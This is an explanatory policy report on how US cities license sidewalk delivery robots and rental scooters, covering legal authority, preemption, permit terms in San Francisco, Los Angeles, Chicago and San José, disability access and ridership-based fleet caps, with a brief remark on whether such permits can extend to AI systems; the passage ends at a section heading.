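# City permits for delivery robots, scooters and robotaxis as a model for local oversight of AI

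## What is a city permit for a machine, and where does the power to issue it come from?

A city permit for a machine is written permission for a company to run devices on land the public uses, for a limited time and on conditions the city sets. The conditions cover matters such as how many devices the company may put out, where and how fast they may travel, and what the company must report. Since 2017, cities in the United States have written such rules for delivery robots and rental scooters, and have tried to write them for driverless taxis, over which they have less legal authority. The operator is the company that runs the fleet and holds or needs the permit.

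### The machines

A delivery robot is a small electric vehicle that carries goods along sidewalks and across streets at crosswalks. Most statutes call it a personal delivery device, or PDD. In *Local Authority and Emerging Technology* (2024), a survey of state law for the National League of Cities, Bauer, Funk and colleagues describe devices as light as eight pounds and state laws that allow devices of 550 pounds or more. States typically cap the speed at between 4 and 12 miles an hour and usually require a person to monitor the robot, either on site or remotely. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. A rental scooter is an electric scooter that a rider unlocks with an app and leaves in public space.

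Scooters belong with delivery robots and robotaxis, even though a person steers them, because one operator owns the whole fleet, tracks it over a data connection and can lock the scooters remotely. Shared bikes reached the streets first, but scooters spread fast, and in several cities operators set them out without asking anyone. American riders took 38.5 million scooter trips in 2018, according to *Guidelines for Regulating Shared Micromobility* (2019), a manual from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO). San Francisco banned scooters and then, as Government Technology reported, let them back in under a trial program. Scooter rules became a template when NACTO turned the early experience of many cities into a standard set of permit terms that any other city could copy.

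San Francisco went further and wrote a rule for devices that did not yet exist. Route Fifty's *San Francisco moves to manage tech testing on its streets* (2019) reported that some companies were testing technology on city streets without local officials' knowledge. Norman Yee, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that "our residents are not guinea pigs". The board responded by creating a general permit for new devices in public space. The rule's text sets out every stage, so it serves as the worked example below.

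### Four sources of power

The US Constitution does not mention cities. *Urban Robotics* (Woo, Whittington and Arkin, 2018), a study of how cities regulate robots, starts its legal account from this omission and explains that states hold the general power to govern, while a city has only the powers its state gives it. Four of those powers matter for machines.

The most direct source of a city's power to issue permits is its control of the right-of-way, the land reserved for public passage, such as streets, sidewalks and curbs. States typically let cities regulate its use, as the National Academies' *Transit Agencies Providing or Subsidizing Innovative Micromobility Projects* (2024) explains. A scooter company cannot do business without using the right-of-way. Galveston, Texas, for instance, requires a permit to offer shared scooters on its streets.

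City permits draw on the police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety, welfare and morals. A city also relies on this power when it sets a speed limit or orders a company to remove a broken device.

A city can also use its business licensing power to require companies that trade within its limits to register, pay a fee and follow rules. NACTO argues that a scooter's location determines where the rental business takes place. On this view, although the rider pays through an app, the transaction ends on the sidewalk, so the city may treat the rental like any other street commerce, such as an ice cream stand.

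Land-use control, or zoning, is the power to decide what owners may build and do on each parcel of land. It applies to vehicles less often, though Woo and colleagues note that Chandler, Arizona, changed its zoning code to make room for driverless cars to pick up and drop off passengers. Courts tend to treat zoning as a local matter. California courts presume that state law does not override a local rule on the location of land uses unless the legislature has clearly indicated otherwise.

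### Home rule and Dillon's Rule

How much a city can do with these powers depends on its state. Under Dillon's Rule, a city has only the powers its state has granted it, so it can license robots only if a statute allows it to. Under home rule, the state grants the city general lawmaking power, and the city may act within the limits of that grant without asking each time.

Woo and colleagues distinguish two parts of home rule. Initiative is the ability to make policy without a specific grant of authority, and immunity is the ability to resist when the state wants to undo that policy. Many cities have considerable initiative but almost no immunity. Where home rule rests on an ordinary statute rather than the state constitution, the legislature can override any city action.

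Bauer and colleagues sort the states into 28 with home rule, four with Dillon's Rule (Alabama, New Hampshire, Vermont and Virginia) and 18 they class as mixed or unclear. These labels are a poor guide to what a city may do about a particular machine. West Virginia is a home rule state, yet it was the only one that entirely barred its cities from regulating delivery robots. In Virginia, which follows Dillon's Rule, a state statute lets any city or county ban the robots from sidewalks it designates. A city with a specific grant of power in a Dillon's Rule state can therefore have more authority over a machine than a city with general powers in a home rule state.

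### How a state takes the power back

Preemption occurs when state or federal law displaces a city's rule, or when federal law displaces a state's. Lawyers distinguish three forms. Suppose, for example, that a city limits delivery robots to three miles an hour.

- **Express preemption.** The legislature passes a statute under which no city may regulate delivery robots. The limit is void, and nobody has much to argue about except how far the wording reaches.
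- **Conflict preemption.** The legislature gives robots the right to travel at six miles an hour on every sidewalk in the state and does not mention cities. An operator could obey both rules by driving slowly, but the city has taken away what the state gave, and a court will probably strike the limit down.
- **Field preemption.** The legislature passes a long code on robot insurance, brakes, lights and operator training, puts a state agency in charge, and happens to leave out speed. The city's limit contradicts nothing in the code. A court may still find that the state meant to cover the whole subject and left no space for cities.

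Field preemption is the hardest of the three to predict, because the judge has to infer what the legislature intended from how much it wrote. *O'Connell v. City of Stockton*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2007, is an example. Stockton seized cars used to buy any quantity of illegal drugs. State law allowed seizure only for serious offenses such as manufacture and sale, and did not mention buyers' cars. The court ruled against Stockton, holding that the state's drug code was so thorough that the legislature's omission of buyers' cars had to be treated as deliberate. The court also ruled against the city's seizure of cars used to solicit prostitution, but on the ground of express preemption, because California's Vehicle Code forbids local rules on any matter the code covers unless the code itself permits them. That provision matters a great deal to any California city with plans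 for robotaxis.

In a later case, *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey*, the California Supreme Court distinguished local rules about where an industry may operate from rules about how it operates, which is probably the most useful distinction for the rest of this subject. Voters in Monterey County had banned new oil wells and the underground injection of oil wastewater. The court struck down the ban because a state statute let a state official decide which extraction methods were suitable. It left local authority over the location of drilling untouched, and it distinguished the ban from a county rule, upheld in an earlier case, that restricted logging to certain zones. Neither case concerned robots, but the same reasoning suggests that a city is on firmer legal ground when it chooses which sidewalks a robot may use than when it specifies how the robot's software should detect a pedestrian.

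Bauer and colleagues counted 26 jurisdictions with delivery robot laws as of September 2023, including the District of Columbia. Thirteen let cities regulate the robots freely, twelve let them do so within limits, and West Virginia didn't let them do so at all. Across the three technologies in the survey (AI, delivery robots and facial recognition), 51 percent of states restricted local authority in at least one, and 37 percent expanded it in at least one. Twenty-six states had some AI law, but only six of those laws affected cities. These AI figures call for caution because the survey mostly covered whether a city could use AI in its own offices, not whether it could regulate a company that sells AI, and because state AI law has changed a lot since 2023.

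Woo and colleagues argue that states should leave cities this power because residents bear the risk of living among the machines, and because a city and a company can adjust streets and devices to each other in small steps, which a distant legislature cannot do. Companies answer that a patchwork of local rules would slow innovation. That objection is stronger for machines that travel farther. A delivery robot may always stay within a mile of one restaurant, while a robotaxi can cross several city limits in an afternoon. Even NACTO, which represents cities, concedes that scooter riders ignore municipal boundaries, and it advises neighboring cities to coordinate.

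### Permits and their relatives

Cities let companies operate on the street through permits, contracts and franchises, which people often confuse. A permit is a standard permission, open on the same terms to any operator that qualifies, and is usually short and fairly easy to revoke. NACTO recommends terms of six to twelve months, with a new application each time. A contract is an agreement with an operator the city has chosen, often through competitive bidding. It lasts longer than a permit, may give the operator exclusivity, and binds the city as well. Most North American cities run their station-based bike share systems under contracts. A franchise is a long-term grant of the right to occupy the streets, such as those for power lines and cable television, and the city cannot simply withdraw it the following year.

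A pilot program is a trial with an end date and an evaluation. Pittsburgh ran one for delivery robots in two neighborhoods over six months in 2021, with a steering committee of residents and other stakeholders to judge the results. Pennsylvania had already preempted most local regulation of the robots, so the city ran the pilot partly to learn about them before they arrived in large numbers.

A moratorium is a temporary ban on an activity while a government studies it or writes rules for it. In 2020, the state of Vermont imposed one on police use of facial recognition and told a council to recommend a policy to replace it.

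### The life of a permit

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019) created an Office of Emerging Technology and made it unlawful to operate a new kind of device on the sidewalks and other public land that the city's Public Works department controls without a permit. (The city already had a separate and much narrower permit for delivery robots, with a citywide limit of nine, according to San Francisco Public Works.)

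An operator first submits an application and pays a review fee, initially $2,006. It must describe the device and its route, explain how it will use the photographs and other data it collects, and provide the operating manual, including instructions for bringing the machine to a complete stop. The office then consults every affected city department. Its director considers whether the device benefits the few at the expense of the many, how it may affect jobs, whether the trial poses unknown or unreasonable risks, and how the company has behaved under earlier permits. These criteria are broad, and the Los Angeles Times said at the time that nobody quite knew how the office would apply them. The operator also posts notices at the test site for 20 days while the public comments, and the Public Works director may hold a hearing.

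Approval comes with conditions. A device may not exceed three miles an hour. It must leave six feet of clear path on commercial streets and four on residential ones, and carry a unique identifier with the operator's contact details. The operator must hold insurance, cover the city against legal claims and let city staff watch the tests. Before starting, the operator also needs a notice to proceed, which the office issues once the operator has proved that it holds every other approval the project requires.

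Each month, the operator reports aggregated data from its tests, along with a record of collisions, malfunctions, complaints and emergency calls. The permit lasts at most twelve months, and the city may extend it once, for at most twelve more. After that it expires automatically, so a company that wants to keep operating needs a lasting rule from the city. The office publishes an evaluation and recommends whether the city should allow, regulate or prohibit the device.

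If an operator breaks a condition, the city can suspend the permit, immediately if there is an imminent threat to public safety. It can revoke the permit after a public hearing, and the operator can appeal that decision to a Board of Appeals. Administrative fines are capped at $1,000 a day for each violation, which a well-funded company could easily pay, so losing access to the street is the heavier penalty. NACTO reports that some cities have had success with 48- to 72-hour suspensions or fleet cuts instead of fines.

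The ordinance also exempts a company from needing the office's approval if federal or state law independently authorizes everything it plans to do. A robotaxi operator with state permits could plausibly claim this exemption. The city could repeal the exemption, but the state's authorization would remain valid.

### Machines without a place

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors defined an emerging technology as one or more "physical objects" for use on, above or below city property or the right-of-way. The ordinance covers software only as part of such an object. Every stage of the permit depends on the technology being physical. An inspector can examine the device, the city can impound it, and the operator needs ground that the city controls.

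A city's control over its streets and curbs does not give it a way to regulate advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, often long ones, with little supervision.) A company can train a model in one state, run it in data centers in several others and serve a customer in San Francisco without placing anything on a San Francisco street. The city keeps its police power over harms to residents, its licensing power over companies that do business there, and its zoning power over any building that houses the computers. The question is whether a method of governing machines in a particular place can extend to AI systems that have no fixed location.

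## What do cities require of sidewalk delivery robots?

Delivery robots spend nearly all their working time on ground that cities control, so permits should work better for them than for most machines. But cities have reached very different results. San Francisco allows only nine robots citywide, all for testing, while Los Angeles's 2021 rules allowed a single company to run up to 225 commercially.

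### From a ban to a permit

San Francisco's rule began with a warning in the fall of 2016, when Walk San Francisco, a pedestrian safety group, told Supervisor Norman Yee about a delivery robot in nearby Redwood City and predicted that robots would soon arrive in San Francisco. Yee's office was too busy to act. About five months later, his aide Erica Maybaum learned of a blog article about a robot already on the city's sidewalks. She contacted Public Works, the transportation agency, the police and the supervisor for the Mission district, and none of them knew about the robot. This is Maybaum's account, as reported in *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2023), a study based on interviews with officials and robot companies around the Bay Area in late 2018.

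San Francisco supervisor Norman Yee first proposed banning delivery robots. Parents' groups, neighborhood associations and merchants supported the ban, but some of his colleagues doubted that the problem was real. Yee also wanted to support local businesses, and one robot company, Marble, was based in the city. In December 2017 the Board of Supervisors passed a permit system instead, without a dissenting vote. *San Francisco Sours on Rampant Delivery Robots* (The Guardian, 2017) reports that Yee, who told the paper that "not every innovation is all that great for society", still considered it the most restrictive law of its kind.

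The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) includes the wording that supervisors deleted as they revised it. Yee's ban would have made every robot trip a misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail. The supervisors' first permit proposal set a speed limit of two miles an hour, allowed two robots per company and required a person within 15 feet of each robot. They raised these limits to three miles an hour, three robots and 30 feet in the final version. They also deleted an exemption for robots authorized by state or federal law, although they included a similar exemption in their 2019 ordinance on other new devices.

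### What San Francisco demands

San Francisco's permit covers only testing. *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, the section of the Public Works Code that the ordinance created, makes any other use of a robot on a sidewalk illegal. A company may deliver real orders during a test, but the city offers no commercial permit, even if the test goes well.

A permit lasts up to 180 days, and the Public Works director can extend it twice by 90 days each time, for a maximum of 360 days. To get an extension, the company must hand over all its test data and describe any safety incidents. Each company may test up to three robots, and the city allows nine at a time across all companies. The supervisors wrote these limits into the law, so the director can't raise them even if the tests go well.

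Robots may travel no faster than three miles an hour, roughly walking pace, and must yield to pedestrians and bicycles. They need headlights and a warning noise. A human operator must stay within 30 feet for the whole test. This is probably the most expensive condition in the law, because a delivery robot saves money by replacing a courier, and it saves little if an employee has to accompany it.

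The location rules exclude most of the places where people order dinner. Companies may test only in districts zoned for production, design and repair, the city's term for light industrial land. They must also avoid streets where the city's traffic safety program, Vision Zero, has found a concentration of serious injuries. The sidewalk must either have an effective width of six feet or have room for both the test and a path for people with disabilities.

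In *Public Works Order No. 187703* (2018), which filled in the details of the law, San Francisco Public Works recommended that robots be no more than 25 inches wide. A 25-inch-wide robot leaves 47 inches clear on a six-foot sidewalk. That is enough for one wheelchair user to get by, since federal accessibility standards generally require a clear path of at least 36 inches. But two wheelchair users couldn't pass each other beside the robot, because they would need about 60 inches.

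The company must carry general liability insurance (Public Works set the minimum at $1 million), as well as automotive and workers' compensation insurance. It must also indemnify the city, so if a robot injures someone who then sues San Francisco, the company pays. These conditions protect the city's budget and make it more likely that an injured person can collect compensation. They do little to prevent injuries, except that an insurer may charge a careless operator more.

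Before any of this, the company must complete a public process that includes 20 days of posted notices, as under the 2019 ordinance. It must send the city dated photographs to prove that the notices went up, and explain how it has considered possible labor disputes with its workforce. A hearing, which was optional under the 2019 ordinance, is required here for every application.

Opponents have ten days to appeal the director's decision to the Board of Supervisors. An appeal costs $300, though the city may waive the fee for neighborhood groups. The company cannot run its robots during the appeal, and the board can take up to 90 days to decide, so one opponent could delay a six-month test by three months.

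A company that breaks its permit conditions can lose the permit immediately, and if the director revokes it, the company can never get another. Within a year of issuing the first permit, Public Works had to send the supervisors a report that summarized the data and made recommendations. San Francisco could have used this report to improve on its initial guesses.

### One permit

No company applied at first, which Maybaum blamed on the strict requirements. The fees can't have been much of an obstacle. SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing* reports that they were $860 for one robot, $1,540 for two and $1,995 for three.

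Postmates, a food delivery company, received the first permit on August 15, 2019 (Restaurant Dive, 2019). The permit allowed three robots in Potrero Hill and the Inner Mission on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. A city spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that these areas had few pedestrians and that Postmates had worked with the city on the guidelines. Marble had also applied, according to PYMNTS's *Postmates Testing Robot Delivery In San Francisco*.

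Kovacic and colleagues report that only Postmates obtained a permit. None of the three companies, Postmates, Marble and Starship Technologies, the Estonian company that had started the first large trials, went on to deploy robots in the city. In 2023 the researchers described San Francisco as "in limbo". The program still exists. Public Works revised its form, the *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025), in January 2025 and kept the limit of three robots. The City of San Francisco also publishes instructions for appealing a robot permit.

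An adviser to Starship argued in 4brad's *San Francisco bans delivery robots* that the law was largely a ban, since it allowed only a trivial number of robots, on industrial streets and at low speed. The adviser has an obvious interest, but I think the record supports the claim. The law kept sidewalks clear, but it was a poor way to learn whether robots and pedestrians can share them, because the city limited the robots to areas with few pedestrians and required a person to accompany each one.

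There is a reasonable case for starting that way. Torsten Scholl, co-founder of the robot company TeleRetail, told Kovacic and colleagues that he preferred to begin in business and industrial areas because the technology wasn't ready for unpredictable crowds. But a cautious first stage only makes sense if a second follows, and San Francisco never wrote rules for one.

The companies could operate elsewhere. Starship turned to university and corporate campuses and by 2023 was delivering on 18 of them. Kiwibot, which started in Berkeley, was delivering on 26. Kovacic and colleagues conclude that a city has limited power to shape how robots develop when other cities compete to offer easier terms.

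Palo Alto was one of the more permissive cities. When it revised its rules in 2018, Starship asked for longer permits, more areas to operate in and a speed limit of 5 miles an hour instead of 2.4, and the city council approved all three. Researchers found that robot rules across California at the time were largely based on Starship's machines, because Starship had arrived first and later cities borrowed from earlier cities' rules.

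### Los Angeles bets on discretion

Los Angeles treated delivery robots as a business to manage. The *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) from the city's transportation department, LADOT, let a company base up to 75 robots in each of three neighborhood council areas and add up to three more areas that scored low on the city's equity index. Companies did not need anyone to walk alongside the robots, and could supervise them remotely if they gave the city each remote operator's name, location and proof of training.

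Robots could travel at up to 5 miles an hour on sidewalks and 15 on roads, and could weigh no more than 100 pounds. The annual fee was $10,000 for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for more. Companies also posted a bond of $100 per robot, which the city could spend on removing and storing abandoned ones.

Much of the document covers stopped robots. LADOT distinguished parking, meaning more than an hour in one place, from dwelling, meaning an hour or less. It banned parking on sidewalks and in crosswalks but allowed dwelling on most of the sidewalk, though not at corners, curb ramps, bus stops, disabled parking zones and other places where a stopped robot does the most harm. Once the city reported a badly parked or broken robot, the company had two hours to deal with it.

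Los Angeles allowed many robots but kept a great deal of control over them. LADOT could change any permit term at any time, and a company that objected could only give up its permit. The department could also end a permit at will, and the operator then had ten business days to clear its robots from the streets. It could raise or lower a company's fleet size based on performance and revise the speed limit based on collision and injury data. In San Francisco, raising the speed limit requires a vote of the Board of Supervisors.

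Companies might reasonably dislike this much discretion, since it is hard to invest in a fleet that an official can remove in two weeks. Residents also have a complaint, since Los Angeles mostly requires companies to attend community meetings and write an outreach plan, while San Francisco guarantees residents a hearing before each permit. I would still rather have adjustable rules than fixed ones for a machine that changes every year, provided somebody looks at the collision data.

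Cities also differ on advertising. Los Angeles lets a robot carry only silent advertisements for its operator or the operator's customers. West Hollywood, a small neighboring city, charges fees and directs a share of robot advertising revenue to accessibility. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes broader interest among cities in using revenue and data from the robots to improve sidewalks. The money could do some good, but a city that earns more when there are more robots has a reason to regulate them leniently.

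### Chicago's pilot and the 2026 wave

Chicago used its existing two-year, non-renewable permit for businesses that no license covers. In the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), the mayor's office proposed to amend the city code so that robots could use sidewalks and crosswalks under this permit, within set zones.

Chicago also said what it wanted to learn from its pilot, which too few cities do. Gia Biagi, the transportation commissioner, wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The council authorized the pilot in 2022, and the robots can stay past May 2027 only if it acts again. Political resistance has grown since the pilot was authorized. The 1st Ward surveyed its residents and refused to let the robots expand there.

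In 2021 San José took part in a pilot of Kiwibot's robots with Pittsburgh, Detroit and Miami-Dade County, but it still had no robot permit to issue when Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics put robots on its sidewalks in April 2026. (Serve grew out of the Postmates project that San Francisco had licensed in 2019.) The city instead made informal agreements with both companies, based on council policies about greenhouse gases and transit, according to 商傳媒's *聖荷西送貨機器人無規範上路 道爾達什巨型機將登場引隱憂* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of Bay Area reporting.

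San José city staff presented draft rules at an online meeting in July 2026, when the two companies already had 35 robots between them, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. Companies would need a yearly permit, insurance and an agreement to cover legal claims. Smaller robots would carry flags so that people could see them. The city could fine a company or revoke its permit. Staff set no cap on the number of robots but kept the option of withholding permits if "the numbers are getting too high". They planned to take the draft to the city council in the fall.

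| | San Francisco (2017) | Los Angeles (2021) | San José (2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing only | Commercial delivery | Commercial delivery |
| Length of permit | 180 days, plus two 90-day extensions | One year | One year |
| Robots allowed | 3 per company, 9 citywide | 75 per neighborhood area, in three areas at first | No fixed number |
| Sidewalk speed limit | 3 mph | 5 mph | 5 mph |
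| Fee | $860 to $1,995 per application | $10,000 or $20,000 a year | $200 to $250 per robot a year |

San José also has to decide whether to let DoorDash, the delivery company, run a much larger robot, called Dot, in bike lanes. Dot is about five feet tall, weighs 350 pounds and can travel at 20 miles an hour. Amie Ashton, a former board chair of the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition, worried that a slow or broken robot would trap cyclists in narrow lanes with barriers on the side, 商傳媒 reported. San José plans a one-year trial of robots in bike lanes and would extend the trial only if it succeeds.

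Fremont, a nearby city where a contractor builds Dot, moved faster by using an encroachment permit, the ordinary permit for occupying part of a street. The City of Fremont's *DoorDash Delivery Robots* lists speed limits of 5 miles an hour on sidewalks and 16 in bike lanes. The permit runs through March 2027, and DoorDash describes a first phase with no more than three robots. Fremont also required the company to reach out to cyclists and disability groups.

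Other governments took up the question in the same year. Glendale imposed a moratorium, Culver City chose a pilot, and Miami-Dade County scheduled a vote for November 17. Toronto had already adopted the most restrictive rule in December 2021, when its council banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes after objections from disability advocates.

### Wheelchairs and white canes

A stopped robot that most pedestrians could step around may block a wheelchair user, particularly at a curb ramp, which is often the only way off the road. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a graduate student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship robot had stopped on the ramp she needed while she was crossing a busy street, leaving her stuck in the road as the light changed. The university paused the robot trial. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show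 that a robot can endanger a wheelchair user without a collision or even a long delay.

The time limits for removing a stuck robot look poorly matched to the danger. Los Angeles gives companies two hours after a report from the city, and San José's draft allows "a reasonable amount of time". Either limit may be fine for a robot blocking half of a wide sidewalk, but neither helps someone who has ten seconds to get out of a crosswalk. Los Angeles also bans robots from dwelling at curb ramps, which is much closer to what Ackerman needed because a robot breaks the rule by stopping there at all. San Francisco's guidelines are weaker, since companies need only "minimize" stopping within five feet of a ramp.

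Blind pedestrians need to be able to detect a robot's presence. San Francisco Public Works recommended that a robot's body sit no more than 12 inches off the ground, because a white cane could sweep underneath a higher one. It also called for colors that stand out from the background and lights that people with low vision can see from ten feet away and that don't flash at rates that could affect people with epilepsy. The warning sound had to be loud enough for people nearby to hear but no more than five decibels above the surrounding noise at 25 feet.

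Los Angeles required delivery robots to carry a sign in Braille and raised letters so that a blind person could identify a robot and report it. But the sign only helps someone who has already found the robot, and they probably can't read it while the robot is moving.

Injuries are harder to assess. A resident of Arizona has sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked them down and fractured their spine, according to 商傳媒. Carl Hansen, who runs government relations at Coco, said that robots very rarely get stuck on sidewalks and don't stay stuck for long. Both could be true, but the lawsuit's allegation is unproven, and Hansen's assurance doesn't establish how often robots block sidewalks. To check his claim, a city would need to know the number of blockages per trip, where each one happened and how long it lasted. San Francisco and Los Angeles both require reports of collisions,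 but those wouldn't cover a robot that blocks a ramp for 40 seconds without hitting anything.

At the San José meeting, several people urged the city to consult more disabled residents. That seems right to me, partly because those residents are the most likely to notice failures that operators don't log.

### Do the robots replace cars?

Companies and some city officials argue that the robots cut traffic and pollution. Zach Rash, Coco's chief executive, says that electric robots replace some car trips and gather useful data about sidewalk problems. San José's transportation staff made a similar argument and added that robots could bring food and medicine to people who have trouble getting around. This benefit deserves some weight because it suggests the robots could help disabled residents as well as harm them.

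A delivery robot reduces car traffic only if it replaces a car trip. If the meal would have come by bicycle, or the customer would have walked to the restaurant, the robot removes no car and adds a machine to the sidewalk. Kovacic and colleagues cite an estimate that robots can make the last leg of a delivery up to 15 times cheaper, and cheaper delivery probably means more deliveries, some of which would never have been car trips.

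Los Angeles requires operators to report the number of deliveries and the time, distance and route of each one. These data don't show what kind of trip, if any, the robot replaced. LADOT can also make companies send a city survey to their customers, and asking how they would otherwise have got the meal would help more than collecting more route data. Chicago set out to answer this question, but until a city does, the claim that robots cut emissions is plausible for suburbs where most food travels by car and doubtful for dense neighborhoods with many bicycle couriers.

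The claim about sidewalk data is easier to check. In June 2026 the Los Angeles City Council asked for a staff report on using robot data to help manage city property such as sidewalks, and on any savings (*Adopted Budget Recommendation*, 2026). A 2017 draft of San Francisco's ordinance required companies to share information about sidewalk quality, but the city's supervisors deleted the requirement.

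### Evidence and guesswork

The best-grounded conditions draw on what cities knew before the robots arrived. San Francisco's ban on testing along dangerous streets relies on records of where people get hurt. The rules about clear paths, curb ramps and cane detection rely on federal standards and long experience with disabled pedestrians. None of this proves that a particular robot is safe, but cities can know without studying robots that a blocked curb ramp strands people.

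The numbers in the rules for the robots themselves are mostly guesses. San Francisco's ordinance cites no study for its speed limit, fleet caps or escort distance, and the drafts show that all of them changed during negotiation. The escort distance doubled from 15 feet to 30 over a few committee meetings, and it is hard to see what evidence could have justified the change. Palo Alto doubled its speed limit after a company asked. Insurance minimums also vary, with San Francisco requiring $1 million of general liability cover and Palo Alto requiring between $2 million and $4 million for much the same machine.

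Guessing was reasonable in 2017, when hardly anyone had data, and a low guess was safer than a high one. But the robots have since become heavier. The typical machine that Kovacic and colleagues described weighed about 50 pounds. Coco's robots in San José weigh 100 pounds and Serve's weigh 161, which is more than the Los Angeles rules of 2021 allowed.

The effect of a speed limit also depends on a robot's weight, because the energy of a moving object rises in proportion to its weight and to the square of its speed. A 161-pound robot at 5 miles an hour carries about nine times the energy of a 50-pound robot at 3 miles an hour. Dot, at Fremont's bike lane limit of 16 miles an hour, carries about 200 times the energy of the 50-pound robot. Padding, braking and the robot's shape also affect injuries, but if a city borrows a speed limit from a city with smaller robots, its heavier robots will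 carry more energy at that limit.

Fleet caps may be the requirement based most on guesswork. Nobody has shown that nine robots is the right number for San Francisco or that 75 is right for a Los Angeles neighborhood. San José has in effect declined to guess, which is honest but leaves officials to decide how many robots are too many after the companies have bought them, when saying no is hardest. Cities would do better to set a threshold in advance, such as a certain number of blocked ramps per thousand deliveries, and cut a company's fleet when it passes that threshold. Los Angeles already has most of the necessary powers, since LADOT can shrink a fleet for poor performance, but its rules leave the threshold to the department's judgment.

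## How did cities use permits to manage rental scooters?

Cities mostly guessed how many delivery robots to allow, but they had thousands of rental scooters and a record of every trip. Some cities therefore tied the size of a company's fleet to how much people rode its scooters. They wrote these rules after the scooters had arrived.

### Scooters first, rules second

Bird, a scooter rental company, launched in Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. No local law covered shared scooters then (City of Santa Monica's *Looking Back at the Shared Mobility Pilot Program* (2019)), but the city did require a business license, which Bird didn't have. In December, the city attorney filed a criminal complaint alleging that Bird had repeatedly refused to comply with citations (City of Santa Monica's *City Attorney Files Criminal Complaint Against Illegal Business Operations by Bird Rides* (2017)).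 The complaint contained nine misdemeanor counts, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), and Bird settled in February 2018. It paid more than $300,000 in fines and restitution, CBS News reported.

In June 2018, Santa Monica's council let scooter companies keep operating while it set up a 16-month pilot. The city charged each company $20,000 a year plus $130 per device (Planetizen (2018)). It then chose Bird, Jump, Lime and Lyft from competing applications. The City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Selects Bird, Jump, Lime and Lyft for Shared Mobility Pilot* (2018) lists seven selection criteria, including experience, financial viability and compliance record.

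San Francisco was tougher. In late March 2018, Bird, Lime and Spin put hundreds of scooters on its streets. Between April 11 and May 23, the city's complaint line received nearly 1,900 complaints about them, according to the city's transportation agency, SFMTA (2018), and Public Works impounded more than 500. On April 24, the Board of Supervisors passed a law requiring a permit to park shared scooters in public space. From June 4, the city would impound any scooter without a permit and fine its operator $100 a day for each. It would also refuse a permit to any company that kept operating illegally (San Francisco City Attorney, *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters*, 2018). All three companies removed their fleets.

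Twelve companies then applied. The SFMTA set minimum standards and let applicants compete by exceeding them, so companies offered things the city hadn't specified. Skip offered to put 20 percent of its scooters in the underserved southeast of the city, and Scoot offered swappable batteries, so that scooters wouldn't have to be driven away to recharge. Both won permits, for 625 scooters each in the first six months. The SFMTA rejected Bird, Lime and Spin. Lime's chief executive complained to KQED that the city had picked inexperienced operators who planned "to learn on the job", and the company said it would appeal.

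### Tying the fleet to its use

Without a fleet cap, each company puts out more scooters than people need because it wants the scooter nearest each rider to be its own, and pedestrians have to walk around the surplus. A fixed cap prevents this, but it gives a company with popular scooters the same limit as one whose scooters sit idle. In 2018, Santa Monica's council rejected a fixed cap and chose a "dynamic cap" that would change with use (Streetsblog California, *Santa Monica City Council Unanimously Rejects Hard Cap on E-Scooters*, 2018).

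The City of Santa Monica's *Second Shared Mobility Device Pilot Program Administrative Regulations* (2021) contains the clearest version of the rule that ties fleet size to ridership. The city divides an operator's daily rides by the average number of its devices on the street. If this comes to fewer than four rides per device, the city may order the operator to shrink its fleet within seven days to bring the figure up to four. If all the companies together sustain four or more, the city may raise the citywide cap. Broken scooters left on the street count toward the fleet, so a company can't improve its figure by marking them unavailable. The city checks the numbers against the trip data that operators must send it.

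Real figures show how much this rule could do. From July 2021 through March 2022, riders took 602,304 trips on an average of 1,563 available scooters and bikes, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Scooter, ebike usage continues to lag in new mobility data*. Treating all the operators as one fleet:

- 602,304 trips ÷ 274 days = about 2,198 trips a day
- 2,198 trips ÷ 1,563 devices = about 1.4 trips per device per day
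- 2,198 trips ÷ 4 = about 550 devices

The city could therefore have ordered the companies to remove about 1,000 devices, nearly two thirds of the total. Even the remaining 550 may be too many, because some riders would give up if they had to walk farther to find a scooter, and the fleet would have to shrink again to reach four.

The city evidently didn't enforce the threshold strictly, since the fleet averaged almost three times that size over the nine months. The pandemic had cut demand, which was a fair reason for leniency, but four daily trips per device was a demanding target anyway. In the first pilot's busiest year, riders took about 7,300 trips a day on a fleet that grew from 2,500 to 3,250 devices, or about 2.3 to 2.9 daily trips per device.

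Newer rules set lower thresholds for adding scooters. San José requires 1.5 trips per device per day, according to the City of San José's *Shared Micro-Mobility Permit Administrative Regulations* (2026). Berkeley requires more than one, according to the City of Berkeley's *Shared Electric Micromobility Permit Program (SEMPP) Application* (2026). Santa Monica's 2,198 daily trips would support about 1,465 devices at San José's threshold and nearly 2,200 at Berkeley's. A city that ties its cap to use still has to decide how many scooters it wants, because the threshold it picks largely determines the number.

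| | Santa Monica (2021) | San José (2026) | Berkeley (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Up to four | One | Up to three |
| Fleet size | At most 3,250 citywide, 2,500 in winter | At least 1,000 | At most 1,200 citywide |
| Daily trips per device needed to grow | 4 | 1.5 | More than 1 |
| Where scooters must go | Set shares for eight zones | 15% in priority areas outside downtown | Half in priority areas |
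| Top scooter speed | 15 mph | 15 mph | 15 mph |
| Time to fix a badly parked scooter | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours, or 2 if it blocks disabled access |

### Fees, poorer areas and parking

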